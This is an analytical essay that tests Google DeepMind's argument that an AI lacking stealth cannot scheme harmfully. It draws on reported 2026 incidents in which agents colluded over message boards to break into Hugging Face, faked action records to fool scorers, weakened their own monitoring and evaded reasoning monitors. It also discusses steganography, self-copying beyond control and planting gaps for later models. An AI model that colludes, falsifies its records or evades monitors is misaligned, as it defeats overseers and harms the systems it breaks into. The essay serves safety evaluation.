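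The organisation was much less impressive. Agents developed rules for shared work, such as naming an owner for each job and letting others veto a plan, and one coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments. But they overwrote each other's work and sometimes argued. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. After some agents posted under other agents' names, others introduced digital signatures. At least one agent then trusted these signatures without checking them.

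The agents made little effort to hide from people. They wrote to each other in abbreviated English on a server that belonged to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid human detection, though some agents gave malicious files innocent-sounding descriptions. The agents reasoned much more often about getting past automated security checks.

At least 20% of them also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of which appear to have been small tests. This is more worrying for an operator who relies mainly on automated monitors than for one who has people read the records.

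The agents' behaviour was closer to scheming than that of Anthropic's models, most of which thought their targets belonged to the exercise. The agents often acknowledged that their operators had not authorised the attack, and some tried to deceive the program that would grade them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But their concealment was clumsy, since anyone who opened the board could have seen what was going on.

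#### What each agent understood

An agent that joined the attack needed very little situational awareness of its own. It had to find the board, understand the messages and pick a job. The board supplied the passwords, the techniques and often the assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinating agent.

False beliefs spread in the same way. The agent that started the board told the future coordinator that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags, and this mistake shaped much of what the group did for days. So a group that pools its discoveries may know more than any one member and still be badly wrong about its situation.

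Wijk and colleagues think the group also reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long run. One reason is that some agents spoiled their own chances of passing to find something out for the others. This view is an informed judgement, because nobody has compared the same agents with and without a board.

A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. Large human conspiracies are fragile because any member can inform on the rest. If each of 1,200 people had even a 1% independent chance of informing, the chance that nobody would is about 6 in a million. Copies of a model have much the same dispositions, so adding copies to a conspiracy can raise the risk of exposure much less than adding people would.

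The copies did not all behave the same way, however. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Some agents also reasoned that they had no way to report what they saw. An operator could easily change that by giving every agent a way to contact a person, though it is unclear how many would use it.

#### Signs of silent coordination

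Agents also came up with the same ideas independently. On 8 July, a group of agents was exchanging messages, and a few hours later another agent, unaware of them, started the main board. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second had apparently not seen the first agent's.

Training probably explains some of this. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. Its review found that in rare cases, agents had learned during training to improvise channels when the tool was off, and that training had then reinforced the habit. The research model had also trained while an earlier board existed. OpenAI wiped the messages when it replaced the server on 6 July, but the model kept the habit, and its instances had a new board within a day of the tests resuming.

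#### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues could not read all the records, since many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the reviewed agent's point of view, and worry that its summaries were too charitable. They noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident they would have spotted any. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people therefore depends partly on a reviewer with some of the same tendencies as the agents.

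OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, in which persistent agents had impossible tasks and none of the usual safeguards. In preliminary tests, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. But a company that runs a million agents would still have to worry about rare cases, especially if other agents can learn what one discovers.

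### When colluding agents need secrecy

The agents on the board wrote almost openly, and an early model of collusion helps to explain why. Motwani and colleagues split what an agent is trying to achieve, J, into a main goal g, such as increasing the value of an investment portfolio, and conditions h on how to reach it, such as not committing fraud:

J = g + h

They assume that collusion improves g and that getting caught lowers h. Secret collusion is then better for the agents than honest work, because it brings the gain without the penalty. They also conclude that honest work is better than open collusion, but this is true only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain, which their assumptions don't guarantee. Suppose the gain from collusion is 10 points and the penalty for getting caught is 50. If overseers always catch open collusion, it leaves the agents 40 points worse off. If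 they catch it one time in ten, the expected penalty is only 5 points, so the agents gain 5 points on average without hiding anything.

Agents need demanding skills to collude secretly while somebody reads their messages. Motwani and colleagues tested whether models could hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. The sender and receiver must settle on the same code without discussing it in front of the monitor, and both must then use it accurately. GPT-4 was clearly better at this than the other models, although Motwani and colleagues described the abilities of the time as limited. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is little evidence about current models. It still supports the view that agents need sophisticated stealth when overseers watch their channels closely.

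*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for detecting collusion, gives some of the agents in a group a private channel and observes how the group's behaviour changes. In one classroom scenario, agents use the channel to pursue a secondary goal of delinquency. A language model judges the messages for signs of collusion, while a separate measure based on regret (how far a result falls short of the best available) looks for collusion in the agents' actions. The second measure could help detect agents that coordinate without sending messages.

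### Whether the group needs the abilities instead

Someone who accepts the DeepMind premise could reply that when agents collude, the group has to meet the premise's requirements instead of the individual. Agents have to learn that others exist, find them and agree on a plan, which seems to take more awareness than acting alone. Colluding agents also leave more evidence. If monitoring had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching each of 70,000 messages, it would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one.

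The attack on Hugging Face supports the point about evidence, since people at OpenAI had come across the agents' message boards twice before it began. OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack if it had taken the first sighting seriously. The agents got as far as they did without much stealth because the people who saw the evidence did not understand its importance. OpenAI had monitoring tools and staff on call, so the incident counts against the claim that default oversight reliably stops agents that are poor at hiding. It does not establish how severe the harm could have been.

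The reply is also right that the group as a whole had a great deal of knowledge. It had to contain at least one agent that could find the channel and others that could find the passwords and weaknesses. But most members did not need to find these things themselves. This matters for a safety argument because a developer who tests agents individually for situational awareness could correctly find that most lack it and still misjudge what they can do together.

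The reply fails more clearly for copies that share a blind spot. They don't need to know that the others exist, and they leave no messages. Agents can also help each other by accident. For example, when OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring during routine work, any other agent under the same monitor could have benefited. The reply works better for deliberate leniency, since a reviewer that cheats only when nobody is watching needs a fair amount of awareness and stealth.

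### What tests of a single instance miss

Suppose an instance discovers a crucial setting in only 2% of its attempts, far below the 20% pass mark in DeepMind's awareness tests. It has a 36% chance of failing in all 50 of 50 attempts. But if 100 instances each try once and share a message board, there is an 87% chance that at least one discovers the setting and can tell the rest. Agents in those tests did far better when they knew about the setting, so the message would probably help, provided the finder saw that its discovery was important.

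The same reasoning applies less well to stealth. An agent can pass on a trick that worked, but overseers can also learn from each failed attempt.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that Google DeepMind's framework does not cover risks from interactions between agents, although the company has described such risks elsewhere. The reviewers also could not tell whether the system under assessment was only the language model or included components such as long-term memory. A shared message board is a kind of long-term memory, so agents that share one may know much more than the model did when DeepMind tested it.

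OpenAI's figures show how misleading a test of one agent could be. At most 6% of the agents used the board (about 1,200 of at least 20,000), so a researcher who examined one agent at random would have had at least a 94% chance of seeing no collusion. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off joined in. A test that runs each agent alone would miss this behavior because it gives the agents no opportunity to collude.

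Developers could test for collusion by running instances together, with shared storage and a task that some of them can't complete honestly. A small test could miss collusion that would appear in a large deployment. If each instance has a 0.1% chance of starting a message board, a test with ten instances has about a 1% chance of producing one, while a deployment with a thousand has about a 63% chance. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether instances colluded.

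## How severe the harm from clumsy scheming can be

Poorly hidden agents have deleted years of work, entered a government portal and broken into other companies, but nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to one. Someone who accepts the DeepMind premise can argue that this is because people catch clumsy schemers, stop them and learn from them, so only a skilled schemer can do severe harm.

### The argument from warning and correction

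The argument has four steps:

1. Visibility: a clumsy schemer leaves traces, so somebody soon finds out what it did.
2. Correction: people then stop the agent and repair whatever let it act, so neither it nor its successors can do the same thing again.
3. Limited reach: until then, the agent can damage only what its operator gave it access to.
4. Persistence: the worst harms, such as an AI taking lasting control of a company or a country, would take a long time, and an agent that people keep catching can't last that long.

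Aviation became safe in roughly this way, as investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their practices. But a crash usually destroys one aircraft. If a single mistake could bring down every aircraft of the same type within an hour, investigators would find the cause too late to prevent the other crashes.

Small harms may go unnoticed. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, for example, went unreported for twelve weeks. Large harms, such as a national power cut, are much harder to miss. But when a single act causes a large harm, people may discover the act only by suffering its effects. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses two accidents of this kind as counter-examples to the premise.

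### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a small configuration file for collecting data on possible new attack techniques, and Windows computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

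An automated check missed the faulty data in the file because the check had a bug. CrowdStrike says it released the file because it trusted this check, had tested the same type of file in March, and had released four others since then without trouble. The company released new versions of the software itself in stages, starting with its own computers, and let customers stay a version or two behind. It didn't promise to release configuration files gradually until after the crash.

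CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Its customers needed days to recover. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of Windows machines running its software was back to about 99% of the earlier level on 29 July, ten days after the crash.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The figures range from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. Parametrix sells insurance services and made the estimate within five days, so the total is uncertain. Even if it were five times too high, the loss would exceed the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

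### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital's accident began in late July 2012, when a technician installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function this old code relied on to determine when an order was complete, and had never retested the code.

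On 1 August, the old code processed 212 customer orders. It couldn't detect when they had been filled, so it kept trading for about 45 minutes. Those trades eventually cost Knight more than $460 million. No second technician had checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

Knight had plenty of warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error involving the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit.

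Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the cause while it went on trading. At one point they made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old code there too.

Knight had also learned little from an earlier accident. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without considering more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million under a regulation that already required controls against such errors. Knight's staff had concluded before the later accident that the firm complied with that regulation.

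Even so, the loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. At the same average rate, it would have reached $1 billion after about 98 minutes, although trading losses don't always grow steadily.

### What the two accidents prove

In both cases, one change to a system with privileged access did great damage, and nobody concealed anything. This is direct evidence against the claim in DeepMind's diagram that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers conclude that what mattered was access and the failure of ordinary controls, not covert skill.

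But nobody at either company was trying to do harm, and doing it deliberately might have been harder. A saboteur at CrowdStrike would have needed a file that both crashed computers and passed the check, which means knowing about the bug or finding it by chance. Companies also make many changes that do no damage, but people remember the disasters. The rarity of such accidents is only partly reassuring, because a saboteur can choose a dangerous change and try more than once. The saboteur would still need technical knowledge, though not necessarily stealth.

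A defender of the premise could also reply that neither company had adequate controls. That is a fair point about Knight, which had broken the rules, and perhaps about CrowdStrike, which did not release the file in stages as it did with other software. But the premise then covers only operators whose controls work, and Knight had mistakenly believed that it was one of them.

The strength of the counter-examples also depends on what counts as severe. The reviewers based their threshold partly on British security guidance, which calls harm severe if it costs billions of pounds or kills 101 to 1,000 people. CrowdStrike's outage probably meets that standard, but Knight's loss doesn't. New York's RAISE Act, another of their sources, refers to more than $1 billion in property damage. It is unclear whether business lost to crashed computers would qualify.

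Google DeepMind's own standard for severe harm may be much higher. In a separate paper that the reviewers quote, the company describes severe harms as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact boundary to society. The CrowdStrike outage cost several billion dollars and was mostly over in ten days, so it might not meet that standard, even though it is a good counter-example at the reviewers' threshold.

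The reviewers also imagine an AI version of the accident. An engineer at Google uses a coding agent that can change the settings of live systems. The agent proposes new settings, which pass the automated tests, and a colleague approves them without noticing the danger. A normal change in demand then sets off a chain of failures that cuts off payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The reviewers judge that stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't necessary, and they consider the scenario moderately plausible unless further safeguards are added. The case is hypothetical, but each step resembles something that has happened at some company.

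### How far a clumsy schemer can reach

CrowdStrike's faulty file did so much damage because it reached millions of computers before anyone could react. If the company had first sent it to 1% of them and then stopped, about 85,000 computers would have crashed. At the same cost per computer, Parametrix's estimate of the loss would have been about $54 million. The same file, hidden no better or worse, would then have caused harm well below the reviewers' threshold.

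The argument from limited reach therefore holds when operators actually limit what an agent's changes can affect. Setting such limits is harder with many agents. The reviewers point out that if a company runs many instances of a model, each with narrow access for its job, the instances together may have nearly as much access as a network administrator. An operator who checks each instance's permissions separately could miss this.

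Persistence is the best-supported part of the argument. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to keep operating after people discovered it and tried to stop it. Nobody was trying to stop CrowdStrike's file, because it did its damage before anyone understood the cause.

The reviewers describe how an AI might still get that far. It learns about its surroundings during ordinary work, combines steps that each look harmless, gains access to the systems meant to control it, and then does harm. They argue that the deployment supplies some of the awareness and stealth this takes, so the model needs less of its own. That may be true, but a plan in which no step alarms anyone is stealthy wherever the stealth comes from, and a clumsy model would have to get every step right with people watching.

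An important exception is an act that puts the model beyond correction, such as copying itself to computers its operator doesn't control. Catching the model would then not be enough to stop it, and the reviewers consider such a copy significantly harder to shut down. But the copy would still need computing power and money, and would have to get them while people who knew about it were looking for it.

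### Damage that a later model exploits

A weak model can also make severe harm easier for a stronger one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls this a precursor pathway. For example, a coding agent might make a company's security scanner skip certain files, leaving a gap that a later model could exploit.

DeepMind's own account of sabotage includes cases like this, so the disagreement is about how much skill they require. The reviewers think a model would probably need situational awareness to weaken safeguards deliberately, but generally not stealth, because people could hardly keep up with the volume of AI-written changes. They rate the plausibility of such sabotage as low to moderate but rising, and expect the harm to take months or years to appear.

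They also describe a version that involves no scheming and requires only an AI that can work on its own. Staff first give the AI small jobs such as writing tests and documentation. It does well, so they give it harder work and check it less, until it writes most of the software and few people understand the result. If something then goes wrong, nobody may recognise it. The reviewers call this highly plausible at companies without robust oversight.

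Even a modest loss of scrutiny could help a later schemer a great deal. If reviewers check all of a stealthy model's harmful acts and recognise each one 30% of the time, the model has about a 3% chance of completing ten undetected. If the recognition rate falls to 20%, that chance rises to about 11%.

Someone who accepts the premise can rightly reply that severe harm still needs a skilled model at the end of the chain, but that model needs less skill than it would against intact safeguards. An earlier model is then part of the cause, even though its developer may have correctly concluded that it could not do severe harm itself. To judge what the later model can do, a developer would have to check that the safeguards still work as well as the argument assumes.

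Precursor harm also has weaknesses as a strategy for schemers. A clumsy gap may stay in the code for months, and any audit during that time could find it. Gaps in logging are an exception because investigators rely on the logs to see what happened. A schemer would also need a reason to help its successors, and Apollo Research found no evidence in 2025 that models pursued long-term goals of their own accord. But models can cause damage by accident without such a goal, as OpenAI's agents did when they weakened their own monitoring during routine work.

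### When people see the danger and fail to act

Correction requires people to act on what they see, but Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argues that they may respond very badly. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) In well-known takeover stories such as *AI 2027*, the AI usually has to be highly intelligent because it faces a reasonably competent civilisation. Kendiukhov asks whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic damage to a civilisation that handles new threats badly.

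In one of Kendiukhov's examples, AIs that are slightly better than people at the relevant science work on a dangerous virus with human sympathisers. The work is slow, and the group describes some of it in public. Some people object but have no power, while those with power are busy or think the concern is exaggerated. In other examples, a government orders a laboratory to switch off its safety measures, or companies reject an alignment technique because it raises costs by 2%.

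Kendiukhov supports this with real mishaps. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a model's training reward, so the model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. At Meta, an internal agent posted advice without approval, an employee followed it, and staff could temporarily open sensitive data they had no permission to see.

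These cases are good evidence that capable organisations make careless mistakes, but weak evidence that people would ignore an open attempt to make a deadly virus. Kendiukhov selected them because they were embarrassing, and in both cases the problem came to light without a catastrophe. Kendiukhov also accepts that a full takeover may require significantly superhuman ability, and that scenarios with more competent people may be more likely.

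One commenter on the essay objected that an AI short of superintelligence is much less likely to kill everyone. Progress in AI depends on chip factories and research laboratories, and a clumsy disaster might wreck those while leaving many survivors, who could then no longer build anything more dangerous. This is a good reason to doubt that clumsy AI would cause extinction, but it offers little reassurance about severe harm, since a disaster that shut down the world's chip factories would be far worse than CrowdStrike's outage.

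Another reader hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. Kendiukhov shares this hope and thinks that most futures in which humanity survives include such a near miss, so people may learn only after severe harm. A third objection was that *AI 2027* does not assume a competent US government. The reply was that many existing scenarios assume some incompetence, but not enough.

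Kendiukhov's essay undermines the broad claim that a misaligned model without stealth is safe, because people would have to notice such a model and also be willing and able to stop it. The essay does not refute the narrower claim about scheming, since the AIs it describes wouldn't count as schemers if they worked openly.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 worked as warnings

Developers did respond to the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The company also extended its monitoring. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Pausing puts companies in close competition at a disadvantage, so these pauses are evidence of correction.

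But similar failures had already happened more than once. OpenAI staff had seen agents using message boards in May and June, and agents used another one to organise the July attack. Anthropic's models had been breaking into outside systems since January, but nobody had noticed, so nobody could learn from those incidents. At AISI, agents began taking unsanctioned actions against real people on 25 July, five days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The harm risked was similar, although AISI's mistake was different because it had given its agents internet access on purpose.

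The response improved detection sooner than prevention. The August measures had not fixed the problem, and another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions on 20 September. A monitor flagged it within minutes, and OpenAI then announced a much broader pause. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models.

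In the most encouraging case, the correction came before release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October. If developers regularly did this, many clumsy schemers would never reach the public, although they could still do harm inside the company.

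Developers also have to learn from minor incidents before a severe one happens. Suppose each clumsy incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm. If developers remove the cause after ten incidents, the chance that at least one was severe is about 1%. After a thousand incidents, it is about 63%. Nobody knows the true probability, but the risk adds up with each incident, so a long run of minor ones is only mildly reassuring. In 2026, developers learned from some incidents within days but took months to discover others.

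Correction may also work less well on a schemer than on faulty software. Fixing a bug removes it, but training a model not to break rules might only teach it to avoid breaking them where it expects someone to check. A clumsy model would be bad at predicting where people will check, so its developers would probably see the behaviour again. The risk is greater if the model becomes more skilled but keeps its goal.

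### The premise at three levels of harm

A scheming AI's lack of stealth does little to prevent harm below the reviewers' $1 billion boundary. Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars through a mistake that its own systems had reported by email before trading began. An agent with similar access could do as much damage deliberately, even if it were caught afterward. The DeepMind premise was not meant to cover harm of this size, but most operators would still want to prevent it.

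The premise is weak for a single disaster above that boundary wherever one change can reach millions of machines or people before anyone tests it on a few. CrowdStrike's outage shows that well-run companies have had such systems. No AI is publicly known to have caused this much harm by scheming, and a deliberate attempt might need more technical skill than the accident did. Staged releases and limits on access would reduce the danger more directly than evidence that the model is bad at hiding.

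It remains plausible that an AI would need sophisticated stealth and situational awareness to cause a lasting loss of control. It would have to carry out many steps, survive attempts to remove it and overcome people who knew what it was doing, and none of the incidents of 2026 came near that. Weakened safeguards and a slow human response would reduce the skill it needed, but nobody has shown that they could let a clumsy schemer succeed.

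## What tests of inability can support

A developer who finds that a model is bad at stealth and situational awareness has some evidence that the model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the potential harm and on who is watching the model. Google DeepMind's safety rules include both abilities, and these rules and the company's reports show how much such evidence can support.

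### How Google DeepMind's rules changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets levels of ability at which a model may need extra safeguards. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, described two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model would reach Level 1 if it had enough situational awareness, and enough stealth to evade basic oversight, that the company couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The suggested safeguard was an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A model would reach Level 2 if it might undermine control even with such a monitor in place, and the company could offer only further research as a response. It called both levels illustrative and set no rule for when the risk would be acceptable.

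In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind kept the definition of Level 1 almost word for word but renamed it the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. It tied this level to harm that is significant but not severe. It dropped Level 2 and now associates severe harm from misalignment with higher levels of skill at AI research, such as the ability to automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. The definitions of those levels don't mention stealth.

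| | Stealth that causes concern | Harm | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phuong and colleagues | Top human level | Severe | The inability argument may no longer apply |
| Version 3.0, Level 1 | Enough to get round basic oversight | Severe | Monitoring suggested, no rule for acceptable risk |
| Version 3.0, Level 2 | Enough to defeat monitoring of the model's reasoning | Severe | Further research |
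| Version 3.1 | Enough to get round basic oversight | Significant | Regular risk assessments |

Version 3.1 changed the size of the harm. It did not lower the required stealth from top human level to basic, because version 3.0 already referred to basic oversight. Version 3.1 fits the argument of Phuong and colleagues better than version 3.0 did, since one can consistently hold that severe harm takes expert stealth while lesser harm takes much less.

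Google DeepMind has not explained why it moved stealth to the lower tier. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) gives only a general reason for the new tier, which is to spot less extreme risks sooner. The external review of the inability argument came out in the same month as the update, but the company does not mention it as a reason.

A company can still deploy a model that reaches the new level if safeguards reduce the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if the company judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that such harm would require. Either way, the company now has to make an argument about safeguards or propensities, which an inability safety case had allowed it to avoid.

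A model below every level in the framework counts as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. For misalignment, this extends the inability argument to smaller harms, where it is weakest. A model that can't get around even basic oversight could still delete a customer's records if the customer has no oversight in place. The lower bar partly compensates for this because fewer models will fall below it, and Google DeepMind also applies safeguards to models that have not reached any level. But inferring low risk from low ability still assumes that someone provides basic oversight.

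### What Google has reported about its models

The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro makes the inability argument. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that such situations could occasionally come up in real use and affect users, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

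That is reasonable for severe harm if the premise is true, and the company did not claim that the deception was harmless. But the same finding would matter more to a customer who lets the model work unsupervised. That customer would want to know how often the deception occurs and what it could damage, and a low stealth score doesn't show either.

Google DeepMind also looked for sandbagging, which Phuong and colleagues had not done in the original study. It found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but none in which it deliberately underperformed.

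Situational awareness improved within three months. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports success rates of almost 100% on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including the one that limits the length of the model's answers. The model was inconsistent on the other challenges and did no better than Gemini 3 Pro on stealth, so Google concluded that it had not reached the threshold for a closer look.

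If the external reviewers are right that most of the awareness challenges depend on a single insight, a model could go from passing a few of them to passing many in one step. The argument would then depend entirely on the stealth tests.

Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most advanced model as of October 2026. In a summary that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the new Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Google is describing the model without its safeguards, and it does not say that the model has reached the level. But this is a much weaker claim than Google made for Gemini 3 Pro, which it said lacked the necessary abilities.

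thezvi adds that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models. Its reasoning is readable by default, but when it has a motive to do so, it can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning, though it then does worse on hard tasks. This resembles the problem that Level 2 described before version 3.1 dropped it. It also affects the safeguard that the framework gives as an example for models at the new level, which is to monitor their reasoning in high-risk deployments inside Google.

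Google no longer relies on inability alone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments of the model's abilities, its alignment (including its tendency to cheat or overreach) and the overall risk of losing control. According to the summary, Google has also built a platform for monitoring its agents and responding to what they do.

### Models from other developers

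An inability argument fails if the model has acquired the ability since it was tested. The scores that Phuong and colleagues published for other developers' models are out of date.

It would be hard to argue that current leading models lack basic situational awareness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. It did so especially often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision. DeepMind's challenges mostly don't measure a model's ability to suspect that it is being tested, which may be more useful to a schemer than the ability to find a setting.

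The evidence about stealth is less certain. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer and failed, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people. These are weak signs of inability, because the maintainer was unusually careful and agents that don't try to hide don't show how well they could. A developer who wants to argue from a model's lack of stealth needs recent tests in which the model tries to be stealthy.

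### What a low score leaves out

Let A mean that the model has the abilities the argument calls necessary, and let H mean that it does severe harm by scheming. Then

P(H) = P(A) × P(H given A) + P(not A) × P(H given not A)

Inability tests give evidence about P(A). Under the DeepMind premise, P(H given not A) is zero, so the whole risk is zero if a model certainly lacks the abilities. But P(H given not A) depends on oversight, and no score on an inability test can reduce it.

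Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the abilities, and a 2% chance of severe harm if it does. Better tests then reduce the 10% to 1%. The effect on the total depends on how much harm an unskilled schemer could do (all the figures are only illustrative):

| P(H given not A) | Risk before the better tests | Risk after them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the premise is true) | 0.20% | 0.02% |
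| 0.1% (close oversight) | 0.29% | 0.12% |
| 1% (little oversight) | 1.10% | 1.01% |

If harmful scheming does require sophisticated stealth and situational awareness, the better tests reduce the risk by nine-tenths. With little oversight, they reduce it by about a twelfth, and the developer would do better to spend the money on checking the model's actions. The last row is probably the most realistic for smaller harms, because an unskilled agent can cause them with only access and an inattentive operator.

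### Evidence about the low-skill routes

To estimate P(H given not A), a developer needs to know how often the model misbehaves, how soon somebody would notice, how users respond to it, and what its instances do together.

#### How often the model misbehaves

Propensity tests matter most where nobody is checking what an agent does. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini's scheming tendencies found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 equally tempting situations at work would misbehave in about 25 of them. An operator who checked 2% of its actions and recognised 95% of the violations would have a 38% chance of catching at least one, and could easily conclude that the agent never misbehaved. Real work is probably less tempting than the tests, so the actual number of violations should be lower.

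If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, its rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean runs are therefore consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or about 300 incidents in 100,000 similar situations. A developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and that result would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

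Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In one passage of reasoning that thezvi quotes, Argon decided against a deceptive action because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That was the right choice, but the reason for it might not apply where Argon expected no researchers to be looking.

#### How soon somebody would notice

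An operator can measure its own oversight with harmless fake violations, like those in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. If the reviewers catch all 59 fake violations in a test, the operator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of violations of that kind. The operator has to plant the fake violations at random among all the agent's actions, including those that nobody normally reads. Otherwise the test only measures how well the reviewers judge the actions they read.

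The same exercise measures detection lag, provided the operator looks at the slowest cases as well as the typical one. Suppose staff stop nine of ten planted violations after ten minutes each and the tenth after thirty hours. The median is ten minutes, but the tenth case accounts for 95% of the total time in which a real agent could have done damage.

It also helps to record every uninstructed action that gets past a control, whether or not the agent tried to hide it, because an operator who records only deception will miss some gaps in coverage.

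A developer can't run these tests for its customers, but it can state how much oversight its argument depends on. A customer who checks less than that would then know the argument doesn't apply. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live data on what systems are doing, and repeated authorisation.

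#### How users respond

Tests with real users can check directly whether harm requires sophisticated stealth. Researchers would give one group of users an assistant that sabotages their work clumsily and another group an assistant that does it skilfully. If both assistants did equal damage, poor stealth would not be limiting the harm in that setting, and a low stealth score would be little reason to think a model safe there.

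The hiring test by Phuong and colleagues came close to this, but its groups were too small to show whether the clumsier Gemini model misled more people than the stealthier one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, the size they found, they would have needed about 390 people in each group, but they had 53 and 109. Recruiting that many people is expensive, but not for a company like Anthropic, which has already paid over a thousand testers to look at permission prompts.

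#### What instances do together

Even when researchers test instances together, a small group may not include the one agent that makes a crucial discovery. Researchers could plant a harmless discovery in the agents' shared storage and count how many agents act on it. This would measure how far one agent's knowledge spreads, without researchers having to wait for a rare discovery.

Such tests can themselves do harm. According to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, about 40 Argon agents that had been given an impossible task and told never to give up tried to get into the real website of the research institute Epoch AI without authorisation, which noticed the attempts. Researchers therefore need to isolate the agents completely, even when testing a model that is already on sale.

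### Why inability tests are still worth running

Much of this evidence is slow and expensive to collect, but inability tests are cheap. Once the challenges exist, a developer can run most of them on every new model without recruiting anyone. Repeating the tests also gives early warning. The jump in awareness that Google reported in February came about eight months before it said it could not rule out that Argon was approaching the new level.

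These tests are also easy to check. An outsider who reads that a model passed three of eleven challenges, against a threshold of nine, can see how the developer reached its conclusion and dispute each step, as the external reviewers did. Developers increasingly rely on broad assessments, in which they run many tests and then make an overall judgment. thezvi thinks this works at a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely at one that only wants to appear safe. A threshold set in advance gives a developer less room to reach the conclusion it wants, but it helps outsiders only if the developer publishes the scores, and Google gave no total for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

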